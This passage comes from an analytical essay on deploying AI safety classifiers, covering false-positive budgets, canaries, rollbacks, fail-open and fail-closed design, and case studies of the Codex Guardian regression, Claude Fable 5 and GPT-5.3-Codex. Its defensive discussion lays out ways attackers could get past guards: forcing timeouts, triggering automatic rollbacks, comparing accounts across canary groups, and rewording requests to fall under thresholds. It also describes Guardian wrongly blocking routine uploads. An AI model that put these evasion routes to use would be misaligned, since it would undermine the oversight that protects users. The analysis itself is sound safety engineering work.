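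SIRF's high precision also depends on how common harm is in its traffic. In a test on 1,000 accounts, 60% of them risky, SIRF caught 71.3% of the risky accounts at a cut-off where 95% of its "risky" verdicts were correct, but it also wrongly flagged about 5.5% of the accounts that were not risky. This cut-off suits a second check on items that another guard has already flagged. On ordinary traffic, where most accounts are harmless, it would produce far too many false positives.

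The cut-off for releasing accounts is less strict than the one for escalating them. Its precision is 85% to 90%, so between one in ten and one in seven released accounts may not have been benign.

Xiaohongshu also adapted SIRF for decisions about freezing accounts, and Wu and colleagues report that wrongful penalties fell by about 70%. In a randomised comparison, users under SIRF were more active each week than those under the old policy. The researchers take this as a sign that SIRF had released genuine users, but releasing spammers would also raise activity, because people can't use a frozen account. The company withheld exact thresholds, volumes and confidence intervals, so the deployment is better evidence that the design can run in production for months than of how much it helps.

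### The Codex Guardian regression

In July 2026 OpenAI reversed an update to Auto-review's reviewer, which is named Guardian in the code. Version 0.144.0 of the Codex command-line program is dated 9 July in a release tracker entry, Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026). The blog post *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* reports that this version gave Guardian a new prompt and that version 0.144.2 restored the old policy on 13 July. It quotes OpenAI's release note for 0.144.2, in which the company blames "a prompting regression".

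The blog also says that Guardian had begun to treat ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. This mistake is plausible because OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says the reviewer should block attempts to send private data to untrusted destinations, and an upload to a developer's own repository differs only in that the destination is trusted. But the blog is weak evidence of how often this happened. For this example, it cites the notes for the faulty release, which came out before anyone could have complained, and the user complaints it lists mostly concern a separate cybersecurity classifier.

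A new prompt can change a guard's decisions as much as new training can, so it needs the same tests and its own canary. OpenAI's approval-rate test is easy to repeat after every prompt edit because users' approvals serve as the labels. A prompt that blocked routine uploads would probably score badly on this test.

According to the release note quoted in the blog, OpenAI restored the request format and the tool behaviour along with the policy. A rollback has to reverse everything that changed together, since an old prompt may not work correctly with requests in a new format. The fix came in a new version of a program that people install on their own machines, so anyone who didn't update may have kept the faulty guard.

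Changing a setting can be faster than releasing a new version. Navigara's *Charley Cunningham*, which reproduces descriptions of changes to OpenAI's code, shows that Guardian was initially controlled by a feature setting. But a setting that only turns the guard on or off can't restore its previous version. For that, the operator needs both versions in place and a setting that chooses between them.

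### When the rollback itself fails

A rollback also runs code, some of which may never have run before. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was protecting its customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites. Its engineers were gradually increasing the amount of each request that the firewall could examine, from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte (Cloudflare, 2025). They noticed that an internal tool for testing new firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size, and they turned it off because nobody needed it just then.

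They did this through a global configuration system that sends changes to every server within seconds. A kill switch then disabled the rule that started the test rules. Engineers had used this switch before and followed the standard procedure, but they had never used it on a rule with the action "execute", which runs another set of rules. The switch correctly skipped the test rules, but a years-old bug made other code crash when it looked for their results and found none.

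Within about a minute, websites that used both an older version of Cloudflare's proxy and its managed firewall rules were returning an error for almost every request. These sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served. Running a silent rule had brought down Cloudflare's network in 2019, but this outage began when engineers switched silent rules off.

Alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident three minutes after the change, but engineers took another 21 minutes to reverse it. Those 21 minutes made up most of the 25-minute outage, since traffic recovered within a minute of the reversal. Cloudflare later said its own security systems had slowed the response by keeping staff from tools they needed.

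By the end of April 2026 Cloudflare had finished building Snapstone, which packages configuration changes and releases them in stages. It monitors service health at each stage and can reverse a change automatically. Teams can use it for a data file or a single control flag. Guardrails have many such settings, including thresholds, prompts and lists of exempt customers, and a mistake in any of them can block as many people as a faulty classifier.

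Turning off the test tool wasn't urgent, so Cloudflare could have done it in stages. An emergency rollback is too urgent to do in stages, so operators need to practice the fast route regularly. While only staff are using a new guard, the operator can practice by rolling it back once for each kind of intervention it makes, because refusals, fallbacks and stopped responses may depend on different code, just as "execute" rules did. The operator then sends one prompt that the old guard should block and one that it should allow, because a faulty rollback can leave the service with no guard at all.

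The drill should also record how long the rollback takes. A guard that blocked everything for 25 minutes at full traffic would use about 12% of a 30-day false-positive budget of 0.5%.

### What to do when the guard breaks

Cloudflare also changed its system so that when part of it fails, it keeps using the last configuration that worked where possible, which the company calls "fail stale". If that isn't possible, it fails open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none. An outage of more than two hours on 18 November 2025 started with an unreadable update to a classifier that detects bots. Under the new rules, the system would reject such an update and keep the previous configuration. If that configuration were missing, it would let traffic through.

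For an AI guard, the equivalent of failing stale is to switch back to the previous guard, which is quick if the operator has kept it running in shadow mode. If no working guard is available, the choice between failing open and failing closed depends partly on how common harmful requests are. The example service handles about 7,000 requests in ten minutes, and on average fewer than one is harmful. Failing closed for ten minutes would block more harmless requests than the budget allows in a day, and on average about 10,000 of them for each harmful request blocked. When harm is this rare, failing open is usually better, except for a guard against the most serious kinds of misuse.

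Failing open is riskier if attackers can cause the failure. If a very long prompt makes the guard time out and the guard fails open, anyone who discovers this can reliably get past it. An operator can therefore set the guard to fail closed when a single request times out and open when the whole guard is down. If timeouts are rare, few harmless users would notice the first rule. An agent can often wait, so failing closed may only delay its user by a few minutes.

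### Who may override the rule

Promotion should need stricter permission than rollback, because a mistaken promotion can affect everyone who uses the service, while a mistaken rollback usually just delays a release. One reasonable arrangement is to let any on-call engineer roll back a new guard without asking the team that built it. Promoting a guard that has failed a gate should need approval from a named person outside that team, with a written reason and an end date for the exception.

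The people with this authority also need working access. Cloudflare has "break glass" procedures that let certain staff give themselves extra permissions in an emergency. Before the outages, only a few people could use them, and only with a limited set of tools. The company has since built backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 people took part in a drill on 7 April 2026.

Cloudflare's release system rolls back automatically if any step fails. Automatically rolling back a guard when its flag rate rises would give attackers a way to remove the guard. On the example service, a 1% canary handles about 400 requests an hour, so someone with an account in the canary could push the flag rate above 7% by sending about 30 obviously harmful prompts. A rise in flags should therefore alert an engineer rather than trigger a rollback. The harmless test prompts suggested earlier for quiet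 canaries make a safer automatic trigger, because outsiders can't change how many of them the guard blocks.

Users can override a guard too. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. Users can also switch to a mode with no approval checks. OpenAI monitors how often users override the Auto-review agent. This is worth copying because the measured false-positive rate falls when the people a guard interrupts most often opt out, even though the guard hasn't improved.

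## Should a guard against grave misuse wait for a low false-positive rate?

A canary rollout starts narrow and widens once false positives are within the budget. An operator can instead block a broad area for everyone on the first day, then let more requests through as the guard becomes more accurate. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The case for a broad start is strongest when a single miss could be catastrophic, the model is new, and blocked users still get an answer from an older model, and it is much weaker without those conditions.

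### What a narrow start leaves open

Starting with a small share of users spares most people from unforeseen errors. It also lets the operator measure the false-positive rate before the guard covers everyone, so the operator is less likely to have to weaken it in a hurry after complaints. For spam or insults, these benefits easily outweigh a few more weeks of exposure in the control group.

A slow rollout does more harm when each missed request is more serious. The example service gets a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its guard catches 95 of those. Suppose the operator runs the guard for 30 days in shadow mode, then one day at 1% of traffic, then a week each at 5% and 25%. Over those 45 days, the service lets through about 4,075 harmful requests that the guard would have stopped at full traffic.

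The operator could instead have enforced a crude early version on everyone from the first day. With the same recall but a false-positive rate of 5%, that version would have stopped those 4,075 requests but also blocked about 2.24 million additional harmless ones, or 550 for each harmful request stopped. That may be acceptable for a guard against biological weapons, but it is far too many for a guard against rude language. The ratio also holds only if nothing else protects the control group. If an older guard already catches 75 of the 100 harmful requests a day, the new one catches only 20 more, and it blocks about 2,600 harmless requests for each of them.

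A split also lets attackers compare the old and new guards. If a service divides accounts evenly between them, someone with five accounts has a 94% chance of having at least one in each group. They can send the same prompt from both, learn what the new guard covers, and send their harmful requests from the account that still has the old one. During a 1% canary, they hardly need to make this comparison, because 99 in 100 accounts don't have the new guard.

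From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic accidentally left its classifiers against biological weapons off the platforms through which contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and produced 133 million exchanges. After the review described earlier, the company considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk.

This is mild evidence that a few weeks of exposure may do no harm. But contractors are hired to do set work, while anyone can join the control group of a public service. In Anthropic's mistake, the setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so nobody could find flagged exchanges without going back to the raw transcripts. A canary should avoid this by running the new guard silently on the control group, so that staff can at least see what got through and close accounts.

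### Releasing a new model behind a broad guard

When the guard protects a new model, the operator can also withhold the model from the public until the guard is accurate. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software. Anthropic says that restricting Fable 5 in the same way until its biology classifier was more precise would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The company instead released it with a broad guard.

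A broad guard on a new model takes little away from users if it triggers a fallback to the model they already had. On 8 June, Opus 4.8 was the most capable Claude model open to most biologists. On 9 June, they could put a biology question to Fable 5 and get an answer from Opus 4.8. They missed an improvement but could still get the same help as the day before. Putting the same guard on a model they already relied on would have set back their work.

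Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives, with some safeguards lifted, to vetted organisations. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, Fable 5's visible classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's outputs). A flagged request went to Opus 4.8, and the user got a notice.

The biology classifier was so broad that it sent most biology and chemistry requests to the fallback. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons and was no longer certain that this was enough. In one test, Mythos-class models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. They outperformed specialised protein models without explicit training for the task. Researchers developing gene therapies need this skill, but someone designing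 a dangerous virus might need it too.

### The safety margin

Anthropic calls the extra breadth a "safety margin". It places cybersecurity requests on a scale with four levels: clearly dangerous, such as building a chain of software exploits; ambiguous, such as finding vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders do; probably benign; and clearly benign. The classifiers block the dangerous and ambiguous requests, and the margin extends the block into the probably benign ones.

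A margin helps against attackers who can make a request look only somewhat less dangerous. Suppose a guard scores requests from 0 to 1, and rewording lowers a harmful request from 0.9 to 0.7. A guard with a threshold of 0.8 would miss the reworded request. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would catch it, but would also catch every harmless request that scores between 0.6 and 0.8, which could easily include the pharmacology student's question about venom.

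Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It reported that outside testers in a bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. These results suggest that the safeguards as a whole were hard to bypass. They don't show how much the wide margin contributed, because measuring that would require running the same tests with a narrower margin.

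Anthropic says that it later narrowed the margin in biology by training the classifier to tell harmless requests from dual-use ones more reliably.

### What "under 5% of sessions" means

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This is a flag rate, not a false-positive rate, because it includes correct interventions.

The 5% figure for Fable 5's guards counts sessions, while the 0.05% figure for the earlier production system counts queries, so together they don't show that the newer guards fired 100 times as often. If sessions average 20 queries and flags are independent, 0.05% of queries is about 1% of sessions, and 5% of sessions is about 0.26% of queries, which makes the gap about fivefold. If flags cluster within sessions, 5% of sessions could be as much as 5% of queries. The systems also covered different subjects, since the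 earlier one screened for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Fable 5's guards stopped most biology and a good deal of cybersecurity.

The average across sessions also depends on what people ask about. Independent evaluators recorded much higher rates on their own tests, which *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* brings together:

| Fallbacks or refusals | Share of | Reported by |
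|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Sessions of all kinds | Anthropic |
| About 8% | Tasks in a general index | Artificial Analysis |
| About 35% | Long tasks for agents | Agents' Last Exam |
| Nearly 100% | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Vals AI |

Vals AI also showed how much a fallback makes up for blocked questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the guards had stopped. When Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56%, in 94th place, so the guards must have stopped at least about 38% of the questions. Yet the same change in scoring lowered Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so anyone who looked only at the index would have missed the problem.

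Anthropic's own apps switched to Opus 4.8 automatically, but developers using the API got a refusal unless they had enabled the fallback.

Exam questions are presumably almost all harmless, so these tests give a better estimate of the false-positive rate for scientists than the session average does. But exam questions differ from scientists' daily work, and Anthropic's figures don't break down false positives by profession, so a hospital pharmacist can't tell from them whether to expect one interruption a month or ten a day.

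### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5's hidden safeguard against frontier AI development weakened the model's answers by design. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman's (2026) Fortune report, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

One argument for hiding an intervention is that an attacker who sees a notice knows the attempt has failed and can reword the request until the notice goes away. If the intervention is hidden, they may not realise there is anything to get round. Anthropic also argued that enforcement through safeguards avoids speeding up the actors most willing to break its terms.

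But a hidden fallback gives every user a reason to doubt every answer, whereas a visible one affects only the people who receive it. On a service with a million requests a day, 0.03% is 300 answers, and users can't tell whether theirs is among them. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to cutting-edge models in an underhand way. Understanding AI reports that others worried academics could no longer benchmark the model properly.

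Some of the criticism would also apply to a visible block. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype used to justify monopolistic behaviour. Goldman notes that the critics included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. An unpopular guard can therefore reduce support for other guards, including those most people would accept.

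Late on 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic announced that these requests would go openly to Opus 4.8 instead.

The visible guards also drew complaints. On 10 June, Understanding AI's writer asked "What is protein?" and triggered a fallback, though the question got a normal answer by the time the article came out. The guard may have been working as designed, since Anthropic had decided to block almost all biology. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

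### Suspension and a stricter return

On 12 June the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no immediate, reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It also says the technique only reached into the safety margin and involved routine defensive work.

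Anthropic nevertheless retrained its classifier to block the technique, which caused the extra false positives on coding mentioned earlier. If its account is right, the retraining prevented very little harm, since an attacker could have got the same help from a weaker model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the bypass, but it named the models it compared, so others could check at least part of the claim.

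The main benefit of the stricter classifier was that people could use the model again. According to *Fable's return and fallout*, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added the new safeguards, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Within days, some users complained that its performance had got worse. Extra fallbacks could be part of the reason, but the complaints alone aren't enough to distinguish fallbacks from other causes.

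Programmers had used Fable 5 for three days with fewer interruptions before the new classifier was introduced, so they had more reason to be annoyed than biologists did in June.

### Letting requests back through

Anthropic relaxed the biology guard on 7 August. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution to spell out which harmless uses are exempt, asked internal and outside experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. Everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork should now mostly reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a fallback model, which for biology is now Opus 5. The pharmacology student may get an answer about blood pressure, but a question about the toxin itself could still trigger the guard.

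Anthropic measured a drop of about 85% in biology fallbacks. If the traffic it measured was typical, at least that share of the earlier fallbacks were on requests that the company later decided to allow. The older guard's precision in biology would then be at most about 15% by the August standard.

But Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the 1 September announcement of the next model, describes the same 85% as a drop in how often the guard fires on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If that narrower description is correct, the figure doesn't measure the guard's precision, because it leaves out requests from researchers and any harmful requests.

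The same announcement says that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity guards. Part of the drop comes from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. If a guard used to fire ten times and now fires four times, and three of the six missing interventions were on vulnerability searches, the policy change accounts for half of the drop. Programmers are interrupted less either way, but the announcement also describes the change as 60% fewer false positives, which counts all six as errors that the guard no longer makes.

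Relaxing a guard reverses the purpose of a canary, because the people in the canary have the weaker protection. Their false positives should fall, but more attacks may get through, and a small canary is bad at detecting that increase.

Shadow mode works much better here. The operator keeps the broad guard in force and runs the narrower one silently beside it. Switching to the narrower guard would release the requests that only the broad guard flags, and reviewers can read a sample of those before the stronger model answers any of them. Starting with a broad guard therefore lets the operator collect evidence about a narrower one without exposing anyone to extra misuse.

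The fallback model wrote the answers to those requests, so to test a guard that also checks answers, the operator has to generate the stronger model's answers privately and discard them. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days in most cases, partly to help reduce false positives, so it would have had the requests it needed. It is unclear from Anthropic's announcements whether the company ran such a test, or whether it ran a canary before the June launch, the July classifier or the August update.

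### How much misuse did the broad start prevent?

Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the rate of misuse that Fable 5's guards prevent, and the company may not be able to either. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cases of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 that involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. These cases show that misuse occurs, but they can't be used to calculate a rate of prevention, and they are weak evidence about Fable 5's guards because they involved other models.

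In *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, HotHardware's Aaron Leong (2026) describes a case from May 2026, before Fable 5's launch. A biology classifier flagged a request to draft a grant application for work that would make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The user had ties to a military research institute. After Claude refused, they used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to reach less restricted models. Another case involved the automated design of toxic venom peptides, a subject close to the student's homework.

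These cases support starting with a broad guard to the extent that they show capable people making requests that look like ordinary science. A guard that flagged only explicit requests to build a weapon would have missed these requests. The cases also show a limit of blocking, since a determined user may try another model.

It is unclear whether the chikungunya request counts as a true positive. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic could not determine whether the researchers' intentions were benign or malicious. Anthropic closed their accounts because they had combined sensitive research with attempts to conceal their work.

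The argument for accepting so many false positives in biology therefore depends heavily on how much harm the model could do, and Anthropic largely made that judgement itself. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, objects that the company disclosed no independent evaluation of chemical and biological risks, although it had given outside testers a version of the model for other risks. Independent testing of that assessment would help biologists judge whether the inconvenience of false positives was justified.

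### GPT-5.3-Codex and the flagged account

Four months earlier, OpenAI had taken nearly the opposite approach. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls this a precaution, since OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. Any logged-in user could use its cyber abilities by default, and OpenAI restricted users whose activity looked risky. OpenAI could perhaps start with narrower restrictions because the model was less dangerous than Fable 5 would have been without its guards.

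OpenAI used a two-stage monitor to check prompts, tool calls and outputs. The first stage aimed to catch as much cyber activity as possible, and a reasoning model then classified that activity. OpenAI also tracked each account's risk over time, with strikes and expert reviews. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that the system sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. The company first applied these checks to whole accounts and planned to apply them to individual requests instead in most cases.

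A mistaken flag affects a user much more when it applies to their whole account than when it applies to a single request. If the guard wrongly flags 0.1% of accounts on the example service, 50 people lose the better model for everything they do, including work unrelated to security. If it instead wrongly flags 0.1% of requests at random, it reroutes the same number of requests, about 1,000 a day, but they are spread across the whole service. About 45% of users would have at least one request rerouted in a month, and most would barely notice.

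Account-level checks do have an advantage against serious attackers. The system card argues that the gravest cyber risks come from sustained campaigns, which are best assessed as a whole rather than one action at a time. An attacker can split a campaign into requests that each look harmless, and only a record of the whole account shows the pattern. An operator could use that record to choose accounts for human review and still reroute only the risky requests.

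OpenAI started rerouting requests before it started notifying users. For a time, only an early test version of the Codex command-line program showed a notice, and OpenAI promised to add notices to its other software within days. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a user of the forum Hacker News reports that the model suddenly became slower and felt different on 12 February. The user turned on detailed logging and found GPT-5.2 listed as the model that had answered. For such users, the fallback was as hidden as Anthropic's weakened answers, even if OpenAI hadn't intended to hide it.

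A bug may have caused some of these errors. In a Hacker News thread started by usefulposter, a commenter says, second-hand, that OpenAI had wrongly flagged some users for cyber abuse and appeared to have fixed the fault. On its *Cyber Safety* page, OpenAI acknowledges that the system may occasionally flag legitimate work and asks users to report mistakes. It doesn't describe the fault or say how many people it affected, only that it expected to reroute "a very small portion of traffic".

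### Verified access

A classifier that reads only the request can't avoid some false positives. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code". The same words could come from a programmer who wants to fix a product or an attacker who wants to break into it. An operator that verifies who is asking can loosen the guard for defenders and keep it strict for everyone else.

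Under OpenAI's scheme, individuals verify their identity online, and companies can request access for a whole team. Researchers who need even more permissive models can apply to an invitation-only programme. Verified users still may not steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems without permission.

Anthropic has similar programmes. Its Cyber Verification Program gives defenders some Opus and Sonnet models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic plans to add Mythos-class models. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals Mythos 5.1 with safeguards adapted to research. By September, however, that programme had enrolled only its first participants, and Anthropic was limiting Mythos 5.1 to US organisations.

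These schemes require innocent people to do extra work to undo the guard's mistakes. One developer in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* accused the company of using "false triggers about cybersecurity" to take back access that users already had. Verification doesn't always help. The user who had found GPT-5.2 in the logs reported that the rerouting later returned despite a completed identity check. OpenAI concedes that its scheme may not suit everyone and says it wants very few users to need it.

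That goal was still some way off in August. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026), a developer's blog post, lists defensive tasks that had set off OpenAI's cybersecurity classifier, such as assessing a known flaw in a program's components or reviewing how a system stores its passwords and keys. The post gives no false-positive rate, but these are everyday jobs for a security engineer.

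An identity check also can't prove good intentions. The scientist who wanted help with the chikungunya proposal might well have worked at a genuine institute. Verified accounts are also valuable to thieves, so the operator still has to monitor what verified users do.

Verified access can lower the public false-positive rate without helping the people who don't have it. In the earlier example, the guard flags 20% of harmless pharmacology questions but only about 0.5% of harmless requests overall. If professionals who send half of the pharmacology questions move to a verified programme, the overall rate for everyone else falls to about 0.3%. The student, who has no employer to vouch for them, still has one in five harmless pharmacology questions flagged.
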